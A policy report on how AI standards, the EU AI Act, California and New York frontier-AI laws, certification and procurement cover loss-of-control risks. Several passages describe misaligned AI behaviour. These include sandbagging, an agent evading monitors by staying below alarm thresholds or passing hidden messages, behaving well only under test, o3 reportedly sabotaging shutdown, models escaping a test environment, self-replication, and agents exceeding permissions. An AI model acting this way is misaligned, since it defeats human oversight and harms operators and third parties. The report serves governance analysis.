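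Guidance can cover a risk before anyone can measure it. For example, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, adds guidance for developers of large models to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894. It lists factors in severe or catastrophic harm, including "loss of understanding and control" of an AI system, harmful deception, and misuse for cyber, chemical or biological weapons. It also covers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous capabilities. The profile says developers should track important risks "even if they cannot yet be measured", which is almost the opposite of OpenAI's condition.

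Much of the Berkeley profile builds on existing NIST provisions. Under NIST's framework, organisations should be able to deactivate AI systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use, and should consider ways of tracking risks that are hard to assess with current methods. Where catastrophic risks are present, development should stop until people can manage them. These provisions apply to loss of control, although they don't use the term. But both the provisions and the profile are voluntary, and a separate group of researchers had to explain how the provisions apply to frontier models.

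### Companies, consensus and secrecy

Companies hold a large share of the seats on the committees whose membership has been counted, but there is much less evidence that they use those seats to keep frontier risks out of scope. In the NIST exercise, a frontier developer gave one of the most precise accounts of what was missing.

Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that the market makes it hard for one company to capture the standards. The comments came from model developers, identity services, cloud platforms and others, and no part of the industry is concentrated enough for one firm's preferences to decide the result. This argument about competition doesn't fully answer the worry about risk, because companies that compete fiercely can still all prefer to avoid strict duties. The trade associations that replied wanted voluntary, non-prescriptive guidance, which would tend to leave risks to each company's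 judgment without anyone having to exclude them by name.

Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, of which it is a member, both wrote to NIST on 9 March, and their letters offer a small clue about the effect of consensus. Anthropic described harm without an attacker as a gap running through NIST's guidance, and the Forum did not. The Forum's letter may have been blander because it had to suit every member, or the Forum may have used its three pages for what it considered most urgent. The need for consensus can't be the whole explanation, because NIST doesn't need its commenters to agree and took the wording on misalignment out of its own profile.

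Secrecy is a plausible cause, since committees can't build on safety work they can't see. Ziosi and colleagues found in their comparison that the companies rarely disclose their threat models, and some of the companies' frameworks allow them to redact information for security or to protect intellectual property. Companies may also hesitate to share information with one another. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, told NIST that companies had lacked clear antitrust guidance since US agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. It wants legal protection for joint work on AI safety and security.

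An older antitrust statement on sharing cyber threat information is still in force, but the Competitive Enterprise Institute points out that it defines this information mainly as technical traces, such as malicious web addresses. A report that a model had deceived its monitors wouldn't obviously qualify. But nobody has shown that a committee dropped a clause for lack of this kind of report.

### The case that little is missing

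Defenders of the present arrangements can fairly reply that no standard has to cover everything. A cybersecurity committee would probably write a worse test for biological misuse than the Frontier Model Forum or a government institute would. Dividing the work leaves a gap only if nobody takes on the risks that a committee leaves out. Work on these has begun in the American project on frontier AI and in IEEE's P3395, but neither has produced a finished standard.

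A stronger reply is that familiar controls work whatever causes the problem. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), published by the think tank Center for a New American Security, sets out ten factors that determine how risky an agent is. Narrow permissions limit what an agent can damage, and isolation keeps it away from sensitive systems. Tamper-proof records let investigators find out what happened, and regular human checks help catch "misalignment or compromise" early.

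On this view, a standard that requires such controls already covers much of the risk of loss of control, even if it doesn't use the term. That is right for an agent that tries to exceed its permissions and fails, but less convincing for one that can do harm within its permissions.

### Where ordinary controls stop

Anthropic's calendar example is a mild case. The agent had no access to email and found another way to send the message, but it hid nothing and pursued no aims beyond its user's. *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI, describes a much more serious case. In a "synthetic insider threat", the agent has legitimate access and pursues aims of its own, like a dishonest employee.

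Each of the usual controls then becomes less reliable:

- **Permissions** can't block a harmful plan in which every step is allowed. The agent might gradually collect data, passwords and influence.
- **Logging** records the steps, but someone still has to recognise the pattern. An agent that understands how its operator monitors it could stay just below the level that sets off an alarm.
- **Testing** may miss the problem if a model can tell when it is under test and behaves well until its release.
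- **AI monitors** may fall for the same deception. Hayum and colleagues cite research in which language models exchanged hidden messages while equally capable systems watched.
- **Human shutdown authority** can become nominal. Once people have handed over a task for long enough, they may no longer know how to do it without the agent.

Mallah recommends relying first on controls outside the model, such as network barriers and permissions that expire, and giving monitoring systems the power to stop an agent instead of only raising an alert. A fixed barrier "cannot be deceived because it does not reason". But it can have flaws, and a model good at finding them may get through, as OpenAI's models did when they left their test environment. Tighter limits also make agents less useful, as Anthropic points out, so businesses will want to give them more freedom, which could let them do more damage.

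Some of the evidence for deceptive or disobedient models comes from artificial tests. Mallah cites Palisade Research's finding that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 evaluations. The result shows that the behaviour is possible and that developers can test for it, but not how often agents do it in real use. Mallah wants evaluators to observe agents covertly for long periods in realistic conditions, and to check whether they behave differently when unmonitored. No binding provision in ETSI's standard requires anything close to this.

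Hayum and colleagues also raise the possibility of an agent that keeps running with no human in charge. It would need to pay for its own computing, copy itself to other machines and evade attempts to shut it down. They ask NIST's AI centre to work out which capabilities would make this possible. Permissions, logs and human checks depend on an operator, so standards addressed to operators would be of little use against an agent without one. Other people and organisations would have to rely on securing their own systems.

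### China's state-led approach

A government that directs its standards bodies can put a risk on their agenda without waiting for companies to agree. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The framework includes the risk that AI systems might acquire resources, replicate themselves and try to seize control from humans. Two months earlier, NIST had removed its much milder wording about misaligned goals. TC260 issued a second version of the framework in September 2025. Ziosi and colleagues list a 2025 document from the Cyberspace Administration of China as a regional effort on frontier AI, alongside the EU's code of practice and NIST's profile.

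The Chinese framework names loss of control as a risk but doesn't require anything. It is meant to guide later rules and standards, and their practical coverage of loss of control will depend on whether they require containing a model or checking the systems that monitor it.

Seven weeks after the first version appeared, SC 42 opened its ballot on the generative AI proposal, which had a project leader from Alibaba. The proposal, however, didn't list loss of control among its risks. The proposers may have kept to risks that other countries would readily accept, or they may have had a different purpose from TC260's. State direction seems to make it easier to name the risk, but there is little evidence that it leads to stricter standards.

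### A verdict for each kind of risk

| Risk | Do the processes leave it out? | Main form of omission | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on an AI system | No | None | Strong |
| Misuse for a cyber or biological attack | Often, in security standards | Exclusion by name, or silence | Strong |
| Agent exceeding its permissions, no attacker | Mostly not | Coverage under another name | Fairly strong |
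| Agent doing harm within its permissions | Largely | Silence | Moderate, and mostly about NIST |
| Model hiding what it does | Yes, in binding text | Silence | Strong for the texts examined, weak on the reasons |

The Coalition for Secure AI and NIST both state in writing that misuse is out of scope. But misuse also has the most alternatives to security standards, including NIST's draft guidance, the companies' own frameworks and the American frontier project. These are all voluntary or unfinished, so someone worried about misuse should focus on getting one of them finished and adopted rather than on changing security standards.

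Security standards largely leave out the risk of a model that hides what it does, but it is unproven that the process for setting their scope excludes it. The main cause of the gap is that standards bodies usually start from an attacker when they identify risks. Slow revision and weak measurement also contribute. The explanation with the least support is that companies deliberately keep the risk out, although confidential drafting would make that hard to detect. NIST's deletion of misaligned goals in 2024 is worth investigating because the agency published the text from before and after the change. The comments it received between April and July might show whether anyone asked for the deletion.

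## How standards gain legal force

A law can attach consequences to a voluntary standard without repeating any of its text. There are five main ways:

| Route | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of conformity | Regulators assume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless someone shows otherwise | Harmonised standards under the EU's AI Act |
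| Safe harbour | A company that meets a designated document counts as complying with a particular duty | Incident reporting in California |
| Citation in a statute | The law mentions standards and makes companies do something about them | Safety frameworks in California and New York |
| Duty to consider | Officials must take standards into account when they make a decision | California's yearly review of its definitions |
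| Trade rules | Governments must base technical regulations on suitable international standards | The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade |

A standard's scope matters most when following the standard gives a company a presumption of legal compliance or a safe harbour. A company that qualifies has a strong defence if a regulator questions it, so it has little reason to look for risks the standard leaves out.

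Trade rules bind governments rather than companies. The World Trade Organization's members have agreed to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. If ISO's standards left out loss of control, a government could use that exception to regulate that risk, but might have to defend the choice to its trading partners. The agreement covers goods, so its effect on AI sold as an online service is less certain.

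### The Commission's request

In the EU, a standard's path to legal force starts with a formal request. The current request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), replaced one made in May 2023, before the AI Act became law. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, all concerning high-risk systems: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC could have refused, but they accepted the first request, and their committee JTC 21 drafts the standards.

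The Commission sent its standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC but not to ETSI, although it wants them to take ETSI's work into account, especially on cybersecurity. So ETSI's EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, even though it has binding provisions on what agents may access. JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, could still borrow those provisions.

The request affects which risks the standards will cover because it requires them to reflect the "state of the art". The European Commission defines this as accepted good practice based on consolidated findings, and says it doesn't necessarily include research "still in an experimental stage". Limits on permissions clearly count as good practice, but a test of whether a model deceives its monitors might not, so an opponent of such a test could cite the request to argue against including it.

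Every harmonised standard also needs an "Annex Z", which matches its clauses to the legal requirements they cover. If the standard covers a requirement only partly, Annex Z must list what is missing. A clause that merely refers to another standard doesn't count as covering the requirements dealt with there. These rules make it harder for drafters to omit a risk unnoticed by leaving it to another body, and they make Annex Z the first place to look for gaps.

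### Why ISO texts on risk are not enough

JTC 21 could have saved time by adopting ISO/IEC standards, but the Commission allows this only where a standard is compatible with the purpose and approach of the AI Act, and ISO/IEC and the Act define "risk" differently.

ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice means the objectives of the organisation using the standard. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and the harms that count are those to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

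Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and the software wrongly rejects some disabled people. The company expects complaints to cost €200,000 a year and a repair to cost €1 million. If it considers only its own objectives, it can record the risk as small and accept it. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts whether or not any of them complains.

Under ISO/IEC's AI standards, organisations should consider effects on individuals and society, so a careful company might decide to repair the software under either approach. But the standards let the company set its own criteria for how much risk to accept, and a law that protects other people can't leave that decision entirely to the company. Members of JTC 21 had a similar objection to ISO/IEC 42001, which covers organisations instead of products.

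The legal definition also may not cover an agent that wrecks its operator's own software, since this can happen without harming anyone's health, safety or rights. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is more likely to be covered if it exposes personal data.

### From a draft to a presumption

National members of CEN and CENELEC normally vote on a draft twice. They comment and vote at the enquiry stage, then hold a formal vote after the drafters revise the text.

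To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 to skip the formal vote on the delayed AI standards if the enquiry result is positive. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), JTC 21 will address any comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. CEN-CENELEC calls this "an exceptional and temporary measure".

Late comments are much less useful under the faster procedure. If a national body notices at the enquiry stage that a draft omits runaway agents, it can still get the first edition changed under the normal procedure. Under the faster one, it may have to wait for the second edition while companies get a presumption of conformity from the first.

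Publication alone does not give a standard special legal effect. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first checks whether the text accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the route. iTeh Standards' entry records a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026, so the standard did not use the shortcut. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission cited it, so the Commission's part took about three months.

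Under Article 40 of the Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements only where they are "covered by those standards or parts thereof". A company may choose not to use the standard, but it must then show for itself that it complies. Regulators can still challenge a company that used the standard, but they have to show what is wrong.

EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, such as keeping records and monitoring products after sale. A provider that follows it gets no presumption that humans can oversee its system or that the system is robust, since those subjects need other standards.

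Legal effect may also make a standard easier for the public to access. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. The European Commission therefore notes that people may request access to the AI standards under EU rules on public documents.

### Late standards and a later law

The Commission set a deadline of 31 August 2025 for all ten subjects, less than ten weeks after issuing the revised request, and JTC 21 missed it by a wide margin.

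| Subject | Standard | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July, cited on 14 October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent for enquiry in May |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Sent for enquiry on 7 May, eight months late; publication listed for January 2027 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent for enquiry on 28 May, fifteen months late; publication listed for May 2027 |

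The risk management row comes from the draft itself, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The expected publication dates for the cybersecurity and logging standards come from iTeh Standards' June catalogue entries, *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*, and may have changed since. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, three months before the listed date for the logging standard. Unless JTC 21 speeds up, the Commission will probably have to extend the request or issue a new one.

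Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development. But of the five published documents it highlights, three are technical reports, one is about the skills of AI ethicists, and only EN 18286 was written to support the Act's requirements.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, citing late standards and the slow creation of national authorities among its main reasons. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that forms part of regulated products, such as medical devices, the rules now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than before. A system already on the market by the relevant date does not have to meet the rules until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August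 2030.

A committee that writes voluntary documents can delay a binding law by failing to finish them. Nothing suggests that JTC 21 did this on purpose, but a company that wanted more time before the rules applied would have had little reason to hurry the committee.

If standards remain late, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", technical rules that it issues itself and that also give a presumption of conformity. The July amendments also require the Commission to request more standards for high-risk systems, to help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety laws together.

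### A code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU handles frontier models separately. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm CMS, so their start did not depend on JTC 21's work. In a process run by the Commission's AI Office, independent experts wrote a code of practice that providers can sign to show compliance.

The code requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It therefore covers the two risks that security standards most often leave out, misuse and models that evade oversight. The experts who wrote it did not need the agreement of national standards bodies, and they started from the Act's concept of systemic risk rather than from an attacker.

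The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. The European Union writes that codes of practice "have limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity. A provider may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but regulators don't have to presume that the provider complies. The amendments also removed the Commission's power to approve the code by a formal legal act.

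In the EU, the document that deals most directly with loss of control gives companies weaker legal protection than a quality management standard does.

The Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and lets providers rely on the code until those standards are published. The Commission's 2025 request doesn't cover them, and neither do the 2026 amendments. A future request could strengthen the coverage of loss of control by turning the code's contents into a standard that carries a presumption of conformity. It could also weaken that coverage if JTC 21 dropped the parts its members couldn't agree on. A group that values the code should ask the Commission to list the code's systemic risks in any such request, because drafters would find it hard to leave out a risk the Commission had named.

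### California and New York

American states have tied standards to law more loosely. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes how the developer "approaches" ten matters, the first being "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

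New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has almost the same list. *A. 9449*, the State Assembly's version of the amendments that finalized the act, requires a framework that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" each item. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the amended act includes the phrase on standards.

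Neither law names a standard or requires a developer to follow one. A developer in California could arguably comply by explaining that it has studied ISO/IEC 23894 and prefers its own methods. The office of the Governor of California (2025) went further than the statute when it summarised the duty as describing how the company "has incorporated" standards, which suggests that the company must have adopted some. The words "in detail" and "handles" in New York's law would make a vague answer harder to defend, but they don't require adoption either.

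However, both laws require a large developer to comply with its own framework. If the developer commits to a standard in that framework and doesn't follow it, the state's attorney general can sue. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation in California, and in New York it is up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million, and the leading developers take in far more.

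Companies benefit from making vague promises under this arrangement, because a promise to "consider" good practice is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to follow a particular clause.

Both laws go further than the security standards in the risks they cover. They require frameworks to address dangers from a developer's internal use of its models, including "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms", and they define catastrophic risk to include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". No finished standard explains what a developer should do about such a model, so an attorney general would have little to measure a framework against.

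SB 53 also has a limited safe harbour. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on reporting serious incidents are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow that document then counts as complying with the state's reporting duties. If it fails to follow the document, it breaks state law. Voluntary NIST guidance could therefore become binding on a company that opted in. An ISO standard couldn't qualify by itself, because it is not a federal document. New York has a similar provision.

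Standards can also influence whom the Californian law covers. Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". It must consider "widely accepted national and international standards" when making its recommendation. The legislature decides whether to change the definitions.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises this approach. The advocacy group wants a federal law that would let agencies start formal standard-setting and then hold companies to the results, including minimum safety measures. It praised New York's original bill for requiring reasonable safeguards and prohibiting the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York later repealed that text and replaced it with the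 version modelled on California's.

Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. If the act allows the office to require a particular standard, and the office does so, that standard would bind developers in New York. Congress could override California's law and replace its duties with stricter or weaker ones.

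### What the frameworks promise

Since these laws rely heavily on companies' own frameworks, their effect depends on what the frameworks contain. For SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave reasons and quotations for each score.

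Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51%, which the researchers call the peer ceiling.

| Part of risk management | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

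The companies could improve most on governance, such as internal audit and clear responsibility for decisions. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. Other industries have used such practices for decades, so a formal standard could help here even if committees are slow. On risk analysis, even the best practices among the companies scored low, which suggests that good practice is still hard to find anywhere in the industry.

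Loss of control was one of the weakest areas. Stelling and colleagues found that companies typically described open research directions instead of safeguards. Most also had almost no process for finding risks they had not already listed, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

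The percentages depend on the benchmark, which comes from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also an author of this study. SaferAI therefore in effect graded the companies against its own model of good practice. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They measured written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes. Companies have had to comply with SB 53 since January 2026 and may have revised their frameworks.

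The finding about vague language doesn't depend on the exact scores, and it matters most for enforcement. The researchers note that what would count as violating a framework "remains legally unclear", which is a problem for a state that fines companies for breaking their promises.

### An agent beyond its permissions

Suppose an employer uses an AI agent to sort job applications. The agent is allowed to rank applicants but not to reject them. One night, with no attacker involved, it sends 400 rejection emails to clear the backlog.

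In the EU, the system is high-risk because it makes decisions about recruitment, so from December 2027 its provider must meet the Act's requirements. The cybersecurity requirement is mainly about third parties who exploit a system's weaknesses, so a cybersecurity standard might leave this incident out. But the Act also requires providers to manage foreseeable risks, make the system resilient to errors and faults, and let people oversee and stop it, whether or not an attacker is involved. If JTC 21's cybersecurity standard covers only attacks, the committee's other standards should cover the agent.

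Under the July amendments, a high-risk system that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This doesn't apply to the AI Act's requirements on robustness or human oversight.

Suppose that JTC 21's risk management standard also overlooks agents that exceed their permissions. If Annex Z discloses the gap, a provider gets no presumption of conformity on that point and must show by other means that it has dealt with the risk. If Annex Z instead lists the whole requirement as covered, a provider that follows the standard can claim compliance, and a regulator has to prove otherwise. The Commission is supposed to catch this error in its review. If it doesn't, the law will not, in practice, require providers to deal with the risk.

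None of the ten requested standards would apply to a coding agent that deletes a customer's database, because writing software isn't normally a high-risk use. The code of practice covers the most capable models, but it is about large-scale harm and is addressed to the model's provider. The gap is in the scope of the law, so better standards from JTC 21 wouldn't fix it. The amended Act mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of the types of technology that outside auditors may be approved to assess.

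California's SB 53 would not apply to either agent. It regulates the developers of frontier models, not the employers who use them, and its definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how high that threshold is. Reports describe no deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The law also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce the behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models escaped during a test of their hacking abilities. It is unclear whether that exception applies, or whether the models deceived anyone. OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the incident.

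A company's framework could close some of this gap. If a large developer promised in its framework to apply ETSI's provision on separate development environments whenever it tests an unreleased model, breaking that promise could cost it up to $1 million in California, even if nobody was hurt. Persuading one developer to add such a promise would probably be quicker than changing the statute or the standard. The developer's lawyers would see the risk, though, and might suggest qualifying the promise with "where appropriate".

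## How standards are used in procurement and certification

Buyers can require a standard where no law does. An AI agent that deletes a company's database falls outside the EU's high-risk rules and California's SB 53, but the company could have required its supplier to limit what the agent can delete. Such a requirement mainly protects the buyer, and only if someone checks that the supplier meets it.

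### Four ways to require a standard

The strongest way for a buyer to use a standard is to cite it in a contract clause, because the buyer can claim damages or end the contract if the supplier breaks the clause. The clause should give the standard's number and year, because a promise to follow "recognised AI security standards" lets the supplier choose an undemanding one. A clause can also be stricter than the standard it cites. For example, ETSI's EN 304 223 only recommends analysing logs for unexpected behaviour, but a buyer can require the supplier to treat every "should" in the standard as a "shall", which is much easier than getting ETSI to change the wording.

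A certificate shows that an outside auditor has checked the supplier. It saves the buyer work, but the auditor may not have examined the risks that worry the buyer. A questionnaire is even cheaper, but the supplier assesses itself. Buyers should attach the answers to the contract so that a false answer is a breach. An audit right lets the buyer or its own expert inspect the supplier. An inspection can reveal the most, but it costs money, and a small customer will rarely get an audit right from a large AI developer.

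### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, according to Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), who calls the standard "AI's first global trust mark". It requires an organisation to have an AI management system, which involves assigning responsibility for AI, assessing the risks, documenting decisions, monitoring performance and responding to problems.

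Private certification bodies, not ISO, certify organisations, usually in two stages. *Volume IX · ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), a self-published guide, describes a review of the organisation's documents, followed by a check on whether the organisation follows them, which includes examining real models. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return each year to check part of the system, and they examine all of it again before renewing the certificate.

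Before the audit, the organisation makes two choices that largely determine how useful the certificate is. It sets the boundary of the management system, which might cover the whole company or a single product. It also decides which risks to treat and which controls to use, and explains why in a statement of applicability. The auditor checks that the organisation made these choices as the standard requires and that it applies the controls.

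If a developer draws the boundary of its certification around the chatbot it sells and leaves out the laboratory where it tests new models, its certificate would still be valid. But buyers would learn nothing from it about tests like the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. If the laboratory is inside the boundary, the developer could record that an agent might escape, judge this unlikely and accept the risk. An auditor could object if the developer gave no reasoning for this judgment, but couldn't fail it for accepting too much risk, because the standard sets no maximum.

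Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025, after an audit by Schellman Compliance, which was accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Anthropic wrote that the certificate covers "our AI management system" and independently validates its framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks. It also wrote that it tests its systems to verify that they "behave as intended", but it didn't attribute this testing to Schellman or name any certified model. Anthropic has released several generations of models since then. A buyer should read the scope on the certificate, which is available in Anthropic's online Trust Center, and ask for the statement of applicability.

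CEPA similarly warns that the certificates do not guarantee that ChatGPT is accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude. DNV, which sells these audits, says in *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* that a certificate demonstrates "commitment" to safe and responsible AI. That description is fair, but buyers usually want to know about results.

A certificate doesn't show whether its holder has fewer incidents than other companies. Anthropic had been certified for 18 months when it disclosed that three of its models had attacked targets during tests. Certification may still have helped, since a good management system ought to discover such events, and Anthropic might have had more of them without one. To measure the effect, researchers would need comparable incident records from certified and uncertified companies. They would also have to account for selection, since careful companies are probably more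 inclined to apply. Unless a supplier can point to such a comparison, buyers should not assume that certification lowers the risk of an incident.

### Auditing the auditors, and certifying products

A company chooses and pays its own certification body, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The main safeguard is accreditation, in which a separate body checks the certifier. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) supports this check by adding requirements for AI audits, including auditors' competence and resources, to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. It was published after Anthropic received its first certificate. In January 2026, BSI became the first certification body that the UK Accreditation Service accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. A buyer should therefore check who accredited the certifier as well as who signed the certificate.

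Even with better auditors, a certificate for an organisation does not certify a model, but a separate project may help address this. In *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), ANSI proposed that SC 42 write guidance for schemes that certify AI systems themselves, in contrast to ISO/IEC 42001 certification, where the auditor assesses the organisation. ANSI identified a lack of international guidance on how to set up such schemes for AI, which is less tangible than the products certifiers are used to.

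The ballot closed in September 2024, and the project now appears to have the number ISO/IEC 42007. The last date in the proposed timetable is 30 July 2027. The finished document will only explain how to build a scheme. Each scheme will need a standard to test systems against, so a product certificate will cover evasion of oversight only if some standard sets requirements for it. Schemes will also have to decide how much a developer can change a model before the certificate lapses.

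### The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that has long run a public register of cloud companies' security, offers a private alternative. Its AI Controls Matrix is a list of safeguards that a buyer can choose from. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that version 1.1, released in June, has 247 control objectives in 18 areas. A new area on model security has 13 controls, whose subjects include the protection of model weights.

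The matrix comes with 320 questions that suppliers can use to assess themselves and buyers can use to assess suppliers. It separates the duties of model developers, cloud providers, application makers and customers. This helps with agents, because the company that sells an agent has often built it on another company's model. But 320 questions are a lot for a small supplier, and a buyer who only needs to know about shutdown would do better to pick out the relevant ones.

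The matrix doesn't yet have finished controls for catastrophic risk, but the alliance is working on them. In *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance announced in April that its new CSAI Foundation would extend the matrix to risks such as "loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behavior". It wrote that many existing controls were too abstract to validate, or too static to capture what a system does while it is running. Its examples of what an assessor might test include:

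- whether anything can bypass a human approval step
- whether a kill switch and rollback still work under pressure
- whether monitoring detects emergent behaviour.

These tests come close to what advocates of a loss-of-control standard want. The last one would be the most relevant to a model that hides what it does, although the announcement doesn't mention concealment.

Work on the Cloud Security Alliance's Catastrophic Risk Annex began in June 2026 with money from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance* (2026) found no specific control text in the May plans. The first phase, due to end in September, was to turn scenarios into controls. The project's own page, *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, schedules pilot audits for 2027 and completion for December of that year. Qualified experts can apply to join the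 group that writes the controls, so the small non-profit discussed in earlier sections could take part. If the pilots go well, buyers may be able to ask for evidence on loss of control before any formal standards body has a standard on it.

### How governments buy

Governments can set contract terms that few private customers could get. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, has a new clause for AI contracts, GSAR 552.239-7001. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause took effect on 19 October and applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It generally doesn't cover a contractor's internal use of AI.

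GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that it can make before formal rulemaking. The clause binds a contractor once it is in the contract. Under the general terms of an earlier edition of the GSA (2026) memo, class deviations apply to new contracts from the effective date, and contracting officers decide whether to add them to existing ones.

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause lets the government run automated tests of a model for safety, bias and other factors the government chooses, and suspend use at any time. The contractor must give notice within seven days of a material change that weakens the model's guardrails. Wiley adds that the contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours and that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service.

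The June draft of the clause required incident reports within 72 hours and tools for human oversight and tracing, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). These duties could help with an agent that oversteps, but the clause is mainly about safeguarding data. An agent might exceed its instructions without its supplier violating the clause, and then the 72-hour duty would not apply. An agency that wants these duties should check whether the final text includes them, and add its own if necessary.

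Defence buyers have separate rules. *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a memo from the Defense Acquisition Regulations System, requires contracting officers to use revised rules on information security and supply chain security. These rules are general, so defence buyers worried about an agent's behaviour may need more specific contract terms.

NIST is writing two sets of guidance that could supply such terms. One of them, the Cyber AI Profile, applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. A preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) came out on 16 December 2025. It suggests putting AI-specific terms in contracts, monitoring suppliers continuously and including the most important suppliers in incident planning, according to the National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026). It also recommends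 naming a human owner for an AI system's actions. NIST held working sessions in April and May 2026, and in November its *Cyber AI Profile* page still listed the project as "Reviewing Comments".

The other set, the control overlays, will adapt SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that federal agencies use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses, including single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. So far it offers a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, and neither would help someone buying an agent.

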